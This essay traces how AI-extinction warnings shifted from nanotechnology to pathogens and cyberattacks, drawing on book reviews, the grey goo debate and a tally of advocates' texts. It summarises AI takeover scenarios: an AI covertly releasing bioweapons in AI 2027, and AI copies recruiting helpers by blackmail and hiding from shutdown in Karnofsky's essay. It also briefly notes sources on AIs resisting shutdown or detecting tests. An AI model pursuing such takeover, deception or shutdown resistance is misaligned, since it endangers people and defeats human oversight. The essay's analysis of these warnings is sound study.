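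Kraus thought the case for extinction rested on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what people would do before anyone built one. He also objected to familiar parts of the story. He wrote that Sable might struggle to start a pandemic if laboratories tightened their security, and he found it implausible that a plague could go on for years without anybody suspecting an AI. Most readers have some idea of how people behave in an epidemic, so they can notice when the characters behave oddly, a check they can't make on a story about nanomachines. Kraus's objections also suggest precautions that a government could take. He concluded that the risk was unproven, but that even a small chance of extinction was arguably too high.

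### What doctors made of it

Doctors know about disease as chemists know about proteins, so their reviews come closest to applying titotal's test to the new mechanism, engineered disease. Mark Huntington, a family physician in South Dakota, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *Family Medicine* in July 2026. He found its tone "not shrill", unlike the predictions about the Y2K computer bug, and stressed that the authors predict only the final outcome, not the route to it. He ranked the danger with climate change and nuclear war, and told family doctors that it concerned them because human annihilation would be "the pinnacle of poor health".

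This doctor read about a cold that causes 12 cancers and did not object, but he never mentions the virus, so we know nothing more about his reaction to it. Lawson (2025), a British general practitioner, was less comfortable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a piece for the British Journal of General Practice, he said it almost made him blush to write down the book's message because it seemed so "melodramatic". He was reacting to the claim in the title, before any mention of disease. Rethink Priorities had suspected similar embarrassment in its British survey. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, called the book "Brilliant" in an endorsement, but publishers print only favourable endorsements.

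### The tally

The table lists 13 reviews by date, with the one undated review next to last. A dash means the answer isn't clear from the reviewer's remarks quoted above.

| Reviewer and outlet | Date | Called the story science fiction? | Remarks on how people die | Main objection | View of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marche, New York Times | 27 Aug 2025 | — | — | Parables and tone | Scornful |
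| Levy, Wired | 5 Sept 2025 | Called the scenarios "too bizarre" | — | Strangeness | Unsure |
| Aron, New Scientist | 8 Sept 2025 | Contrasted the worry with "science fact" | — | The argument | Rejected it |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | Sept 2025 | Yes | Listed the virus among too many twists | Parallel scaling | Took it seriously |
| Collier, Asterisk | Sept 2025 | No | Teased the authors about nanomachines | Unexplained sudden leap in AI ability | Took it seriously |
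| Becker, The Atlantic | 19 Sept 2025 | — | — | Lack of evidence | Rejected it |
| Shariatmadari, The Guardian | 22 Sept 2025 | — | — | Found the conclusions "hard to swallow" | Took it seriously |
| Byron, Washington Post | 28 Sept 2025 | — | — | Parables and vagueness | Partly convinced |
| Ball, The Spectator | 18 Oct 2025 | Yes | Joked about the virus | Missing steps, and the ban | Unconvinced |
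| Watkins, New Statesman | 28 Oct 2025 | Yes, partly as praise | None | The author | Left it open |
| Kraus, Lawfare | 5 Dec 2025 | No | Doubted the speed of nanotechnology and the lax laboratories | Too much certainty | Took it seriously |
| Reason | Undated | No | None | Definition of intelligence, and the ban | Rejected it |
| Huntington, Family Medicine | 9 July 2026 | No | None | None | Accepted it |

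David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, praised the book's clarity and said that anyone who cares about the future should read it. He was one of five reviewers, out of 13, who took the warning seriously. Another five dismissed it or were unconvinced, and three fell in between. One reviewer in each group called the story science fiction, so we can infer little about a reviewer's verdict from that label.

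Alexander, Collier, Ball and Kraus commented on the means of killing, and all but Ball took the warning seriously. If disbelief in the mechanism caused people to reject the warning, we would expect most of these reviewers to have rejected it. This may be because critics who think the whole argument is wrong don't bother with the details of a story meant to illustrate it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement, also found it deeply flawed, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

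### Retelling the story on video

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video on its channel, AI in Context. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes from the book and explains each one. The producers cite simplicity for seven of them and closeness to current AI systems for six.

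Most of the changes concern how Sable thinks. In the video it reasons in words, as today's chatbots do, rather than in the long lists of numbers it uses in the book. It also runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread across hundreds of thousands of chips, which removes the parallel scaling that Alexander disliked. The producers said they weren't criticising the book's realism, but wanted to show that more capable versions of existing AI might be dangerous enough.

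The producers changed the killing less, as far as the list shows. The list's introduction mentions the pandemic's several waves as an example of a plot point they simplified or cut. The last entry covers Sable's use of other versions of itself, including the biomedical specialist that designs the virus in the book, and the producers again give simplicity as the reason. No entry mentions nanotechnology, and the producers never say they changed a means of killing because viewers wouldn't believe it.

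The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources on how realistic the story is. One is an article by Anthropic on why it takes language models seriously as a biological risk. The others cover topics such as AIs that resist being shut down or notice they are being tested. None is about nanotechnology, so the page gives readers a starting point for checking the virus but not the molecular machines.

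### What changed besides the weapon

These reviews can't show how much replacing nanomachines with a disease affected the book's reception, partly because nanomachines stayed in the story. Much else changed between *AGI Ruin* and the book. Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* alone for people who knew the arguments, and the book with Soares for everyone else. Alexander and Watkins both credit Soares with restraining him. The scenario also grew from a paragraph to three chapters. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT, and scientists and company heads had signed the CAIS statement. Other advocates were changing their examples in the same years. Any of this could have made reviewers kinder, and the book's alarming title could have made them harsher.

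There is also no earlier set of reviews to compare these with. Critics at the Spectator or the New Statesman didn't review *AGI Ruin*, so nobody knows whether they would have found diamondoid bacteria more ridiculous than a "mega-cancer". A reviewer's silence about the virus is hard to interpret, because someone with 800 words may have found it plausible or may have thought the parables were a better target.

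Reviewers don't represent the public either, since editors pay them for their opinions and several wrote for magazines with firm politics. Readers seem to have been kinder. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, TheZvi reported that the book's average ratings soon after publication were 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. But people who buy a book with that title are probably worried already, much like the audience that came to hear Soares at Harvard. A lawmaker's aide might know the story only from a headline about third-rate sci-fi.

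## The earlier case of grey goo and nanotechnology research

Nanotechnology had an extinction scenario 36 years before *AGI Ruin*. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that if the assemblers he imagined escaped and kept copying themselves, they might reduce the living world to "grey goo". He saw AI as a related danger, writing in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction" that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines pose "basic threats to people and to life on Earth" (quoted in Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

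Drexler wanted nanotechnology to go ahead. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he explained that he had expected people to be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers, so he sketched a worst case to make them consider both. Polls, published letters and the work of at least one historian record what happened next, so we can ask who lost trust because of the scenario and who didn't.

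### How the scenario spread

*Let Us Prey* (McCray, 2013), a historian's look back at Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, describes the favourable coverage Drexler at first received in Wired, Time and The Economist in the early 1990s. But Drexler did no conventional laboratory research, and the publicity had already made him a "lightning rod for praise and scorn" among scientists. Some of the scorn therefore came well before most people had heard of grey goo.

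In 2000 the Clinton administration launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research in the field. That April, Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired, arguing that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. The essay caused a stir partly because Joy was an insider writing in a magazine that normally celebrated technology and opposed regulation.

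*Prey* followed in November 2002. In the novel, a company with secret military funding loses control of a swarm of nanobots, which hunts people in the desert. Crichton opened the book with a quotation from Drexler, listed him twice in the bibliography, and wrote about nanotechnology for Parade, a newspaper supplement with millions of readers. The book became a number one bestseller. McCray's father, who seems to have learned about nanotechnology from it, described the subject as tiny machines that scientists are trying to build and that "might take over".

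People who worked on nanotechnology expected Crichton's novel *Prey* to hurt them. Chris Phoenix, who studied the risks of molecular manufacturing, complained on Nanotechnology Now that the novel's fictional company, Xymos, was plainly named after a real one, Zyvex. A geneticist had told Phoenix that Crichton's *Jurassic Park* set back public opinion of genetic engineering by a decade. McCray remembers researchers at meetings in 2005 and 2006 worrying over coffee about the effect of a film version of *Prey*, which was never made.

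In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified food, published a report attacking nanotechnology. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, warned of existential threats from new technologies, and newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried too. According to Physics World, the prince's remarks led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo. In 2004 he wrote that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in such robots. He described a much more ordinary worry than the one in the headlines, that a badly tested product could cause a disaster like thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects.

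The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, and they reported in July 2004. Their main recommendations concerned free nanoparticles, whose health effects nobody had properly tested. They considered self-copying machines too remote to need regulation. A member of the working group called the report "a welcome dose of common sense" in Physics World.

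### Smalley's break with Drexler

Richard Smalley, the scientist who did most to separate nanotechnology from grey goo, entered the field because of Drexler. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his involvement in nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of a national research programme, and in 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers could not work. He also said, in a line that Drexler later quoted back to him, that researchers should not let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and that the national initiative should go forward.

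According to Baum, Smalley was motivated both by his view that assemblers were physically impossible and by his belief that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for the field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, mentions only the second motive and says Smalley feared for government funding. That is an opponent's interpretation, but Smalley's own sentence about the nightmare dream makes it hard to rule out.

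In 2003 Drexler and Smalley argued about whether assemblers could work, in four letters that Chemical and Engineering News printed that December. Smalley had said that an assembler would need tiny "fingers" to control each atom, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers and would bring whole molecules together, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal there. Drexler then described a system more like a factory, with conveyors, computers and no water. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together.

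Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 pupils near Houston. They had been invited to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and he found most of the writers deeply worried. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Thirty prize essays are a poor sample, and pupils who call themselves nanogeeks have not obviously turned against the field. According to an article in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, Smalley had given up scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal, and the two men had mostly failed to address each other's arguments. Drexler wrote to the magazine again in June 2004. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he said that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but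 none would endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water.

Smalley also expected the scenario to frighten the public away from nanotechnology. Drexler predicted that falsely assuring people assemblers were impossible would eventually fail and expose researchers to "a destructive backlash".

### What surveys found about people who knew *Prey*

The best evidence on Smalley's prediction is a telephone survey of 1,536 American adults, published in 2004 by the political scientist Michael Cobb and the communication researcher Jane Macoubrie. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg 2005), a review of 20 studies for a network of science museums, reports that 8 percent of the survey's respondents had read the novel *Prey* or talked about it. Knowing the novel did not significantly predict how people weighed the risks of nanotechnology against its benefits.

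McCray cites the same survey as showing that *Prey* made people more positive about nanotechnology. Perhaps the novel's readers were somewhat more positive than average, but no more so than other people with the same education and interest in science. Either way, Cobb and Macoubrie found no sign of harm.

The survey could have missed a moderate effect. *Prey*'s audience made up 8 percent of the 1,536 respondents, or about 120 people. With a group that small, and about 40 percent of the whole sample thinking that nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, the survey would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 13 percentage points between the book's audience and everyone else. Thriller readers may also have liked technology more to begin with, which would hide some of the damage. But the book reached too few people to change national opinion much. Even if it had lowered support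 by ten points among everyone who knew it, national support would have fallen by less than one point.

Cobb and Macoubrie also asked which of five risks it was most important to avoid. Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) gives the answers:

| Risk | Share who put it first |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
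| Particles building up inside people | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrollable spread of self-copying nanobots | 12% |

Grey goo came last at 12 percent, still a large share for a machine that did not exist. A second telephone survey that year, by Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein, let people agree with as many risks as they liked. Sixty percent agreed that nanotechnology might make people lose their privacy, and 16 percent agreed that it might lead to the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots.

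William Bainbridge had tested the charge of crankishness more directly in 2001, before the novel. He asked 3,909 volunteers on the internet, in nearly the words of Joy's essay, whether 21st-century technologies were threatening to make humans an endangered species, and fewer than one in ten agreed. He also asked them about perpetual motion machines and devices that measure the human spirit, and found no correlation between these answers and their views on nanotechnology. People who expected benefits from nanotechnology tended to support nuclear power and the space programme, so Bainbridge concluded that the public saw it as a real technology and not as pseudoscience. But his volunteers don't represent the public, and news coverage of nanotechnology had barely mentioned Drexler's scenario at the time.

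Public opinion of nanotechnology stayed favourable afterwards. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reviewed surveys from several countries and found that about half of people had no opinion, while those who did saw more benefit than risk. In American polls, 42 percent said they had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology in 2006, and 37 percent said so in 2009. General attitudes to science predicted people's views more consistently than knowledge did. The backlash that Drexler expected had not come.

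When the public did worry about nanotechnology, it was mostly about things other than grey goo. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005) summarises a study in which Macoubrie found that Americans were concerned about the lack of research into long-term health and environmental effects. Most of her participants thought a ban would be an overreaction. In workshops on nanotechnology in 2004, members of the British public also raised privacy and safety.

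Hearing about risks did lower trust in business leaders. In another analysis of the 2004 survey, Cobb found that about half of Americans had little trust in them to protect people from the risks of nanotechnology, compared with about three quarters of those who had just heard about risks other than health. Their opinions of the technology itself shifted by ten points at most. The survey did not measure their opinions of whoever had given the warning.

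### Who bore the cost

Nanotechnology research in general kept its funding. In December 2003, two days after the cover date of the issue containing Smalley's last letter, President Bush signed a law that made the national programme permanent. By mid-2010, according to Besley, a project in Washington had counted more than 1,000 consumer products whose makers said they used nanotechnology.

*It's a Smaller World*, a Project Syndicate commentary from the time of the calls for a ban, said that no government-funded research was going into assemblers and called grey goo "a purely imaginary danger". It added that the inventors of the microscope that moves single atoms had never heard of Drexler, and that getting to the future did not seem to require the help of futurists. The New Atlantis reports that Mark Modzelewski, who ran a trade association for nanotechnology businesses, attacked Drexler's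 "fantasies". Drexler had popularized "nanotechnology" as a name for building with assemblers, but he switched to "molecular manufacturing" once researchers were using the older term for almost anything small.

How much of this was due to grey goo is harder to say. Many chemists thought assemblers were impossible, which would have been reason enough not to fund them, and scientists had scorned Drexler before Joy or Crichton wrote about grey goo. According to Drexler, efforts to keep other research clear of grey goo "would spur false scientific denials" of his original ideas. If he is right, the scenario did its damage by giving scientists who wanted to protect their budgets a reason to say that assemblers could not exist. His account is partisan, but it fits the order of events, since Smalley went from admiring Drexler's book to attacking its central idea while the field was seeking government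 money.

Christianity Today's *Let Us Prey* (2003), a review of the novel, says the scenario also discredited milder warnings. The reviewer shared Crichton's concern about self-replicating technology but thought he overstepped so badly that many people in nanotechnology dismissed the book outright, along with its legitimate concerns. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, instead took up the novel's question of how anyone would build a governor, the device that keeps an engine from running out of control, into robots that copy themselves and learn.

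Institutions mostly did the opposite. McCray says that scientists and research managers responded to Joy and Crichton by supporting more study of nanotechnology's social and ethical effects, and the National Science Foundation soon funded two university centres. He adds that crediting *Prey* with the effort would be an overstatement, and discloses that he helped write the proposal for one of the centres. Surveys of nanotechnology researchers, which Besley also reviews, suggest that they worried about effects on health and the environment at least as much as the public did. The extreme warning may have made moderate ones look reasonable, and it at least did not stop scientists who ridiculed grey goo from taking toxic particles seriously.

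### Drexler's second thoughts

In June 2004, Phoenix and Drexler played down the grey goo scenario in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that factories which don't roam or copy themselves would make things more simply and efficiently, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. Drexler still held that one is physically possible, but he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" from the greater danger of what people would choose to do with such powerful technology.

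The retreat did not go smoothly. Drexler complained that one Australian newspaper reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, warning of a far more serious danger from weapons. He thought fear of grey goo had set back real discussion and that swarms of "nanobugs" dominated popular ideas of the subject. Five weeks later his institute welcomed Cobb and Macoubrie's results in a press release, saying that its balanced message had come through "loud and clear". Drexler seems to have overestimated how widely the public shared this image, perhaps because scientists and journalists kept bringing it up with him.

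Asked what he would change, Drexler said he would still have described the dangers, but with a less catchy name than "grey goo". He suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which would have drawn less attention. He would also have switched sooner from imagery inspired by living things to a desktop factory, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. Yudkowsky, who relies on Drexler's technical work, later chose "diamondoid bacteria", a memorable name taken from living things.

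Some of the passage's odder details do answer objections to grey goo. According to Project Syndicate's commentary, assemblers, like bacteria, would run out of raw material and couldn't travel far unless something carried them. Yudkowsky's machines feed on air and sunlight and ride the jet stream. Phoenix and Drexler's argument about incentives doesn't apply to them either, because an AI that wanted to stop depending on human industry might have a use for a runaway replicator, even though people don't. Readers who know the earlier debate may find the passage better thought out than it looks, but others will see only more strange details.

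### What carries over to AI

*Narratives for Nanotech* observes that Americans had almost no history of reacting to nanotechnology, so anyone predicting their reaction had to reason from atomic energy, cold fusion or genetically modified food. Some of those comparisons suggested a public revolt against nanotechnology, which had not happened by 2010. Predicting the reaction to AI from the reaction to nanotechnology could go wrong in the same way.

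Drexler's position resembles Yudkowsky's in some respects. Both were outsiders to laboratory science who described a machine that nobody had built, and experts criticized the machine. In both cases, one vivid phrase became better known than the argument around it. If the pattern holds, Yudkowsky and others closely tied to him should lose a good deal of standing among chemists over his scenario, but it should have little effect on what the public thinks of AI or its dangers.

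The differences between the two cases are at least as important as the similarities. Grey goo was a danger of nanotechnology itself, so if self-copying machines are impossible, the danger disappears, whereas an AI could still cause harm by other means. No working self-copying machine existed, while AI systems exist and have already attacked real companies.

Experts also responded differently to the two warnings. Smalley, the best-known scientist in nanotechnology, called grey goo impossible, and he had a research programme to defend. In AI, Hinton and Bengio are among those warning of extinction, and no one of Smalley's standing denies the risk on behalf of AI research as a whole. Someone who defers to scientists had good reason to dismiss grey goo in 2003 but has much less reason to dismiss extinction from AI now.

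AI also lacks the low public awareness that protected nanotechnology. A large share of Americans had never heard of the field, and few had encountered the swarm in Crichton's *Prey*. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and *The Terminator* has reached far more of them than *Prey* did. The 2004 surveys therefore can't show how a nanomachine story would affect people who already have opinions about AI.

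Finally, Drexler could not give up assemblers, because they were what he wanted people to build. When chemists rejected them, he lost his research programme along with his scenario. People who warn about AI use nanomachines only as an illustration, so they can drop the example.

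## How advocates' examples changed before and after 2023

Advocates' warnings used nanotechnology as an example less often after 2023, mostly because the later warnings came from different people. Yudkowsky kept it in nearly everything he wrote for a wide audience, and most other prominent advocates had never relied on it.

### Before 2023

Yudkowsky told the story of the emailed proteins years before he wrote *AGI Ruin*. A version from the 2010s follows much the same steps. The superintelligence in it doesn't try to earn money, because it is looking for the fastest way to gain power in the physical world.

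Critics used to ask Eliezer Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins without a planet-sized computer. In *AGI Ruin*, he remarked that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts those shapes very accurately. AI progress had removed one objection to his nanotechnology example, though nobody had come any closer to building the nanomachines in its later stages.

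Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a similar story, in which a superintelligence secretly spreads a self-copying weapon around the world and sets it off everywhere at once. Bostrom left open whether the weapon would use nanotechnology or biotechnology. Other writers described scenarios that mention neither technology. In *What failure looks like* (2019), for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control of AI.

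Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, went furthest in looking for a less exotic argument. He published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022, the same year as *AGI Ruin*. He thought many people found the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild", and he wanted to make it feel "more serious and real". He summarised Bostrom's case about superintelligence and then set it aside, because he thought AIs no more capable than people would be dangerous enough.

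His argument is about numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = computing power used in training / computing power one copy needs for a year.

Using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that a company that built a human-level AI around 2036 could run several hundred million copies of it. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human helpers by persuasion or blackmail. They might set up a headquarters on property that a human ally officially owned, so nobody would know to shut them down. From there they could develop bioweapons, build military robots and break into computer systems worldwide.

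The only unfamiliar technology in this story is the AI itself. Karnofsky compared the copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He still warned that the story would "necessarily feel wacky" to people who found such an attack hard to imagine.

### The TIME article and the TED talk

In March 2023, soon after an open letter asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in TIME magazine that the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

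He wrote very little about how an AI would kill people. He said that an AI confined to the internet could email DNA sequences to laboratories, and from there build artificial life forms or go straight to "postbiological molecular manufacturing". The scenario is the same as in *AGI Ruin*, but it leaves out the beaker, the bacteria and the jet stream.

Readers argued about the airstrikes rather than the passage about laboratories. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a thread also called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* opened with long quotations from the article, none of them from that passage. One commenter thought a global ban would not work and was less certain of doom than Yudkowsky, and so expected the article to alienate people and damage the field's credibility. Several others worried about war with a nuclear power.

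Another commenter sent the article to four friends who didn't work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favoured slowing down. A second thought it made sense to add safeguards but found the article overwrought, with links missing from the argument. Inferential distance would lead us to expect that complaint. The article finally put the nanotechnology example before a mass audience, but readers seem to have barely noticed it among proposals they found more alarming.

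A few weeks later, Yudkowsky gave a six-minute TED talk on a few days' notice. He named no weapon. He made the comparison with Stockfish that he and Soares later used in their book, and ruled out only "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes", since he expected an AI to find something quick and reliable.

The host then asked Yudkowsky to sketch one or two possibilities. He began with the example of sending an air conditioner's design back to the 11th century, where people might manage to build it and would still be surprised when cold air came out. He then suggested a synthetic virus that gives people a cold and then alters their brains slightly, so that they become easier to persuade. Next he moved to synthetic biology, and then to the "covalently bonded" machines whose description titotal later attacked. He warned that the further he went, the harder it would be to follow him.

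That warning is one of the few reasons Yudkowsky has given for holding an example back, and it concerns whether listeners can keep up, not whether they will laugh. Some of the audience laughed during the talk, partly at lines he may have meant as jokes. One viewer wrote afterwards that the talk needed specific takeover scenarios, but suspected that people would have focused on whether they could disprove whichever one he chose. Yudkowsky ran both risks, because he gave no example until the host pressed him and then moved within a minute to one of the strangest.

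### Pathogens reach officials

By then, officials were hearing about pathogens from other people. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, walked into the White House in the spring of 2023 with a small black box. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. How much this proved is debatable, but officials could at least see the ingredients, whereas advocates could not have shown them a nanofactory.

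The public warnings of 2023 followed Casagrande more than Yudkowsky. In June, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* with two colleagues. The paper covered bioterrorism, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and AIs that escape human control. In July, Jack Clark gave the UN Security Council his warning about biological weapons, and his Anthropic colleague Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

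In most of these warnings, people do the killing with an AI's help. An advocate who replaces Yudkowsky's nanomachines with Amodei's pathogen therefore changes the attacker from an AI to people, as well as changing the weapon.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario in which an AI itself releases the pathogen came two years later in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and several colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote that they had tried to be as concrete as possible because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", although they acknowledged that they were depicting only one of many possible futures. Yudkowsky set no such goal for his lower-bound example, so readers have more reason to hold Kokotajlo and his colleagues to their details.

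AI 2027 has two endings. In the happier one, the United States slows down and ends up with a superintelligence it can trust. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and according to the scenario's summary, the American AI gives it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. In the other ending, the two countries race and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 takes over. For about three months it works around the human population, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities. It lets them infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

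A hidden infection with a delayed trigger closely resembles the bloodstream machines in *AGI Ruin*. But Consensus-1 has its factories running before it kills anyone, which answers AI Impacts' objection that an AI would still need people to run the power stations.

To estimate how quickly such an economy could grow, the team started with a car factory, which makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. They then noted that plants and insects already copy themselves. The reasoning resembles the case for nanotechnology, but it starts from a factory that readers can picture.

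At least one member of the team seems to have wanted more nanotechnology in the scenario. In *Some quick thoughts AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Larsen wrote that the ending should have been "much crazier", with a far greater role for nanotechnology and superhuman persuasion. He said he had argued for this during the writing and still thought leaving it out was a mistake. Another commenter replied that the team had allowed for such possibilities in a collapsible section about the robot economy.

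The team argued about the choice, and the published version gives nanotechnology a smaller role than one of the writers expected it to have. Neither comment includes the rest of the team's reasons. They may have worried about credibility, or they may have thought a pathogen was the more likely method because an AI could kill everyone with one before it had worked out nanotechnology.

Critics continued to dispute the mechanism when scenarios used something other than nanotechnology. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that death by engineered disease was "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". He made similar points about hacking and persuasion, arguing mostly that people could use technology to defend themselves. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a superintelligence would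 probably find a better way to kill people than any a person could think of, and that in the scenario the defences would have to come from AIs that had all joined the same side. Kokotajlo had used the first objection against titotal in 2023, in an argument about nanomachines.

### Eighteen warnings compared

The table below covers 18 widely read texts and speeches, including most of those described so far. The later ones include ControlAI's campaign statement, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, three speeches from the autumn of 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts led by Bengio.

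The table counts a text under every means it gives for killing or overpowering large numbers of people. Hacking that only gets an AI money or computers doesn't count, so the table leaves out the thefts in the book. Kokotajlo and Coxon described a real cyberattack in which nobody died. The table counts both texts under cyberattacks, but a stricter reader could move them to "none stated".

| Date | Text or speech | Who attacks | Means |
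|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s | Yudkowsky's earlier protein story | AI | Nanotechnology |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | AI | Nanotechnology or pathogen |
| 2019 | Christiano's *What failure looks like* | AI | None stated |
| June 2022 | *AGI Ruin* | AI | Nanotechnology |
| 2022 | Cold Takes | AI | Pathogen, cyberattack, robots |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky in TIME | AI | Nanotechnology |
| April 2023 | Yudkowsky's TED talk, in answer to a question | AI | Pathogen, nanotechnology |
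| May 2023 | CAIS statement | Not stated | None stated |
| June 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues' overview | People and AI | Pathogen, cyberattack, weapons |
| July 2023 | Clark at the UN Security Council | People | Pathogen |
| July 2023 | Amodei at the Senate | People | Pathogen |
| From 2024 | ControlAI's statement | AI | None stated |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI | Pathogen, drones |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book | AI | Pathogen, nanotechnology |
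| 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mostly people | Pathogen, cyberattack |
| September 2026 | Amodei at the UN Security Council | People | Pathogen |
| September 2026 | Kokotajlo at the Senate | AI | Cyberattack |
| October 2026 | Coxon at the New York City Council | AI | Cyberattack |

The counts by period are:

| Means | Before 2023 (5 texts) | 2023 (6 texts) | 2024 to 2026 (7 texts) |
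|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pathogen | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cyberattack or infrastructure | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Robots or weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None stated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The share of texts that include nanotechnology falls from three in five to one in seven. This is consistent with the shift that people describe, but only six of the 18 texts include nanotechnology at all. If its inclusion were unrelated to date, three or more of those six would still be among the five earliest texts about 18 percent of the time. A different choice of 18 texts could also give different counts, and Yudkowsky appears five times here because the dispute is about him.

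The table is more informative about who uses the nanotechnology example than about when. Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote five of the six texts that use it, and Bostrom wrote the sixth. Of the 13 texts that Yudkowsky did not write or co-write, one of the three from before 2023 uses nanotechnology and none of the ten later ones do. Pathogens appear in two of the three earlier texts and six of the ten later ones. So there is hardly any trend to explain once Yudkowsky's texts are excluded.

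Of the ten texts that mention a pathogen, five have people releasing it. The other five warn that an AI will attack on its own initiative, and two of those are from Yudkowsky.

### Why the examples changed

Yudkowsky is the first advocate to check for a change of mind, because he is the one with a record of using nanotechnology as an example. He has added other examples without giving this one up. In 2023 he stopped saying "diamondoid", and in his TED answer he mentioned disease as a way to make people more persuadable. In his 2025 book, disease kills people and the scenario ends with molecular machines. He changed the order and wording of his examples but never said that he had come to doubt the physics, and his belief in the mechanism seems to have stayed the same.

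Kokotajlo is a less clear case. In 2023 he defended the idea that superintelligences could build some kind of nanofactory. In his 2025 scenario, pathogens and drones kill people, and in 2026 he told senators about a real cyberattack. But he made the 2023 remark in reply to titotal's post on nanotechnology, so it doesn't show that he used to lead with that example.

The arrival of new people explains more of the change. Clark and Amodei run an AI company, Casagrande came from weapons inspection, and none of the three had a nanotechnology example to abandon. Amodei used biological weapons as his example in 2023 and again in 2026. Specialists in biological defence now follow the AI forecasters closely. In July 2026 *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, listed the AI 2027 team's new sequel, "AI 2040", first. The same issue reported that SecureBio was telling policymakers to prepare for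 a "Bio Mythos" moment, a reference to Anthropic's Mythos model.

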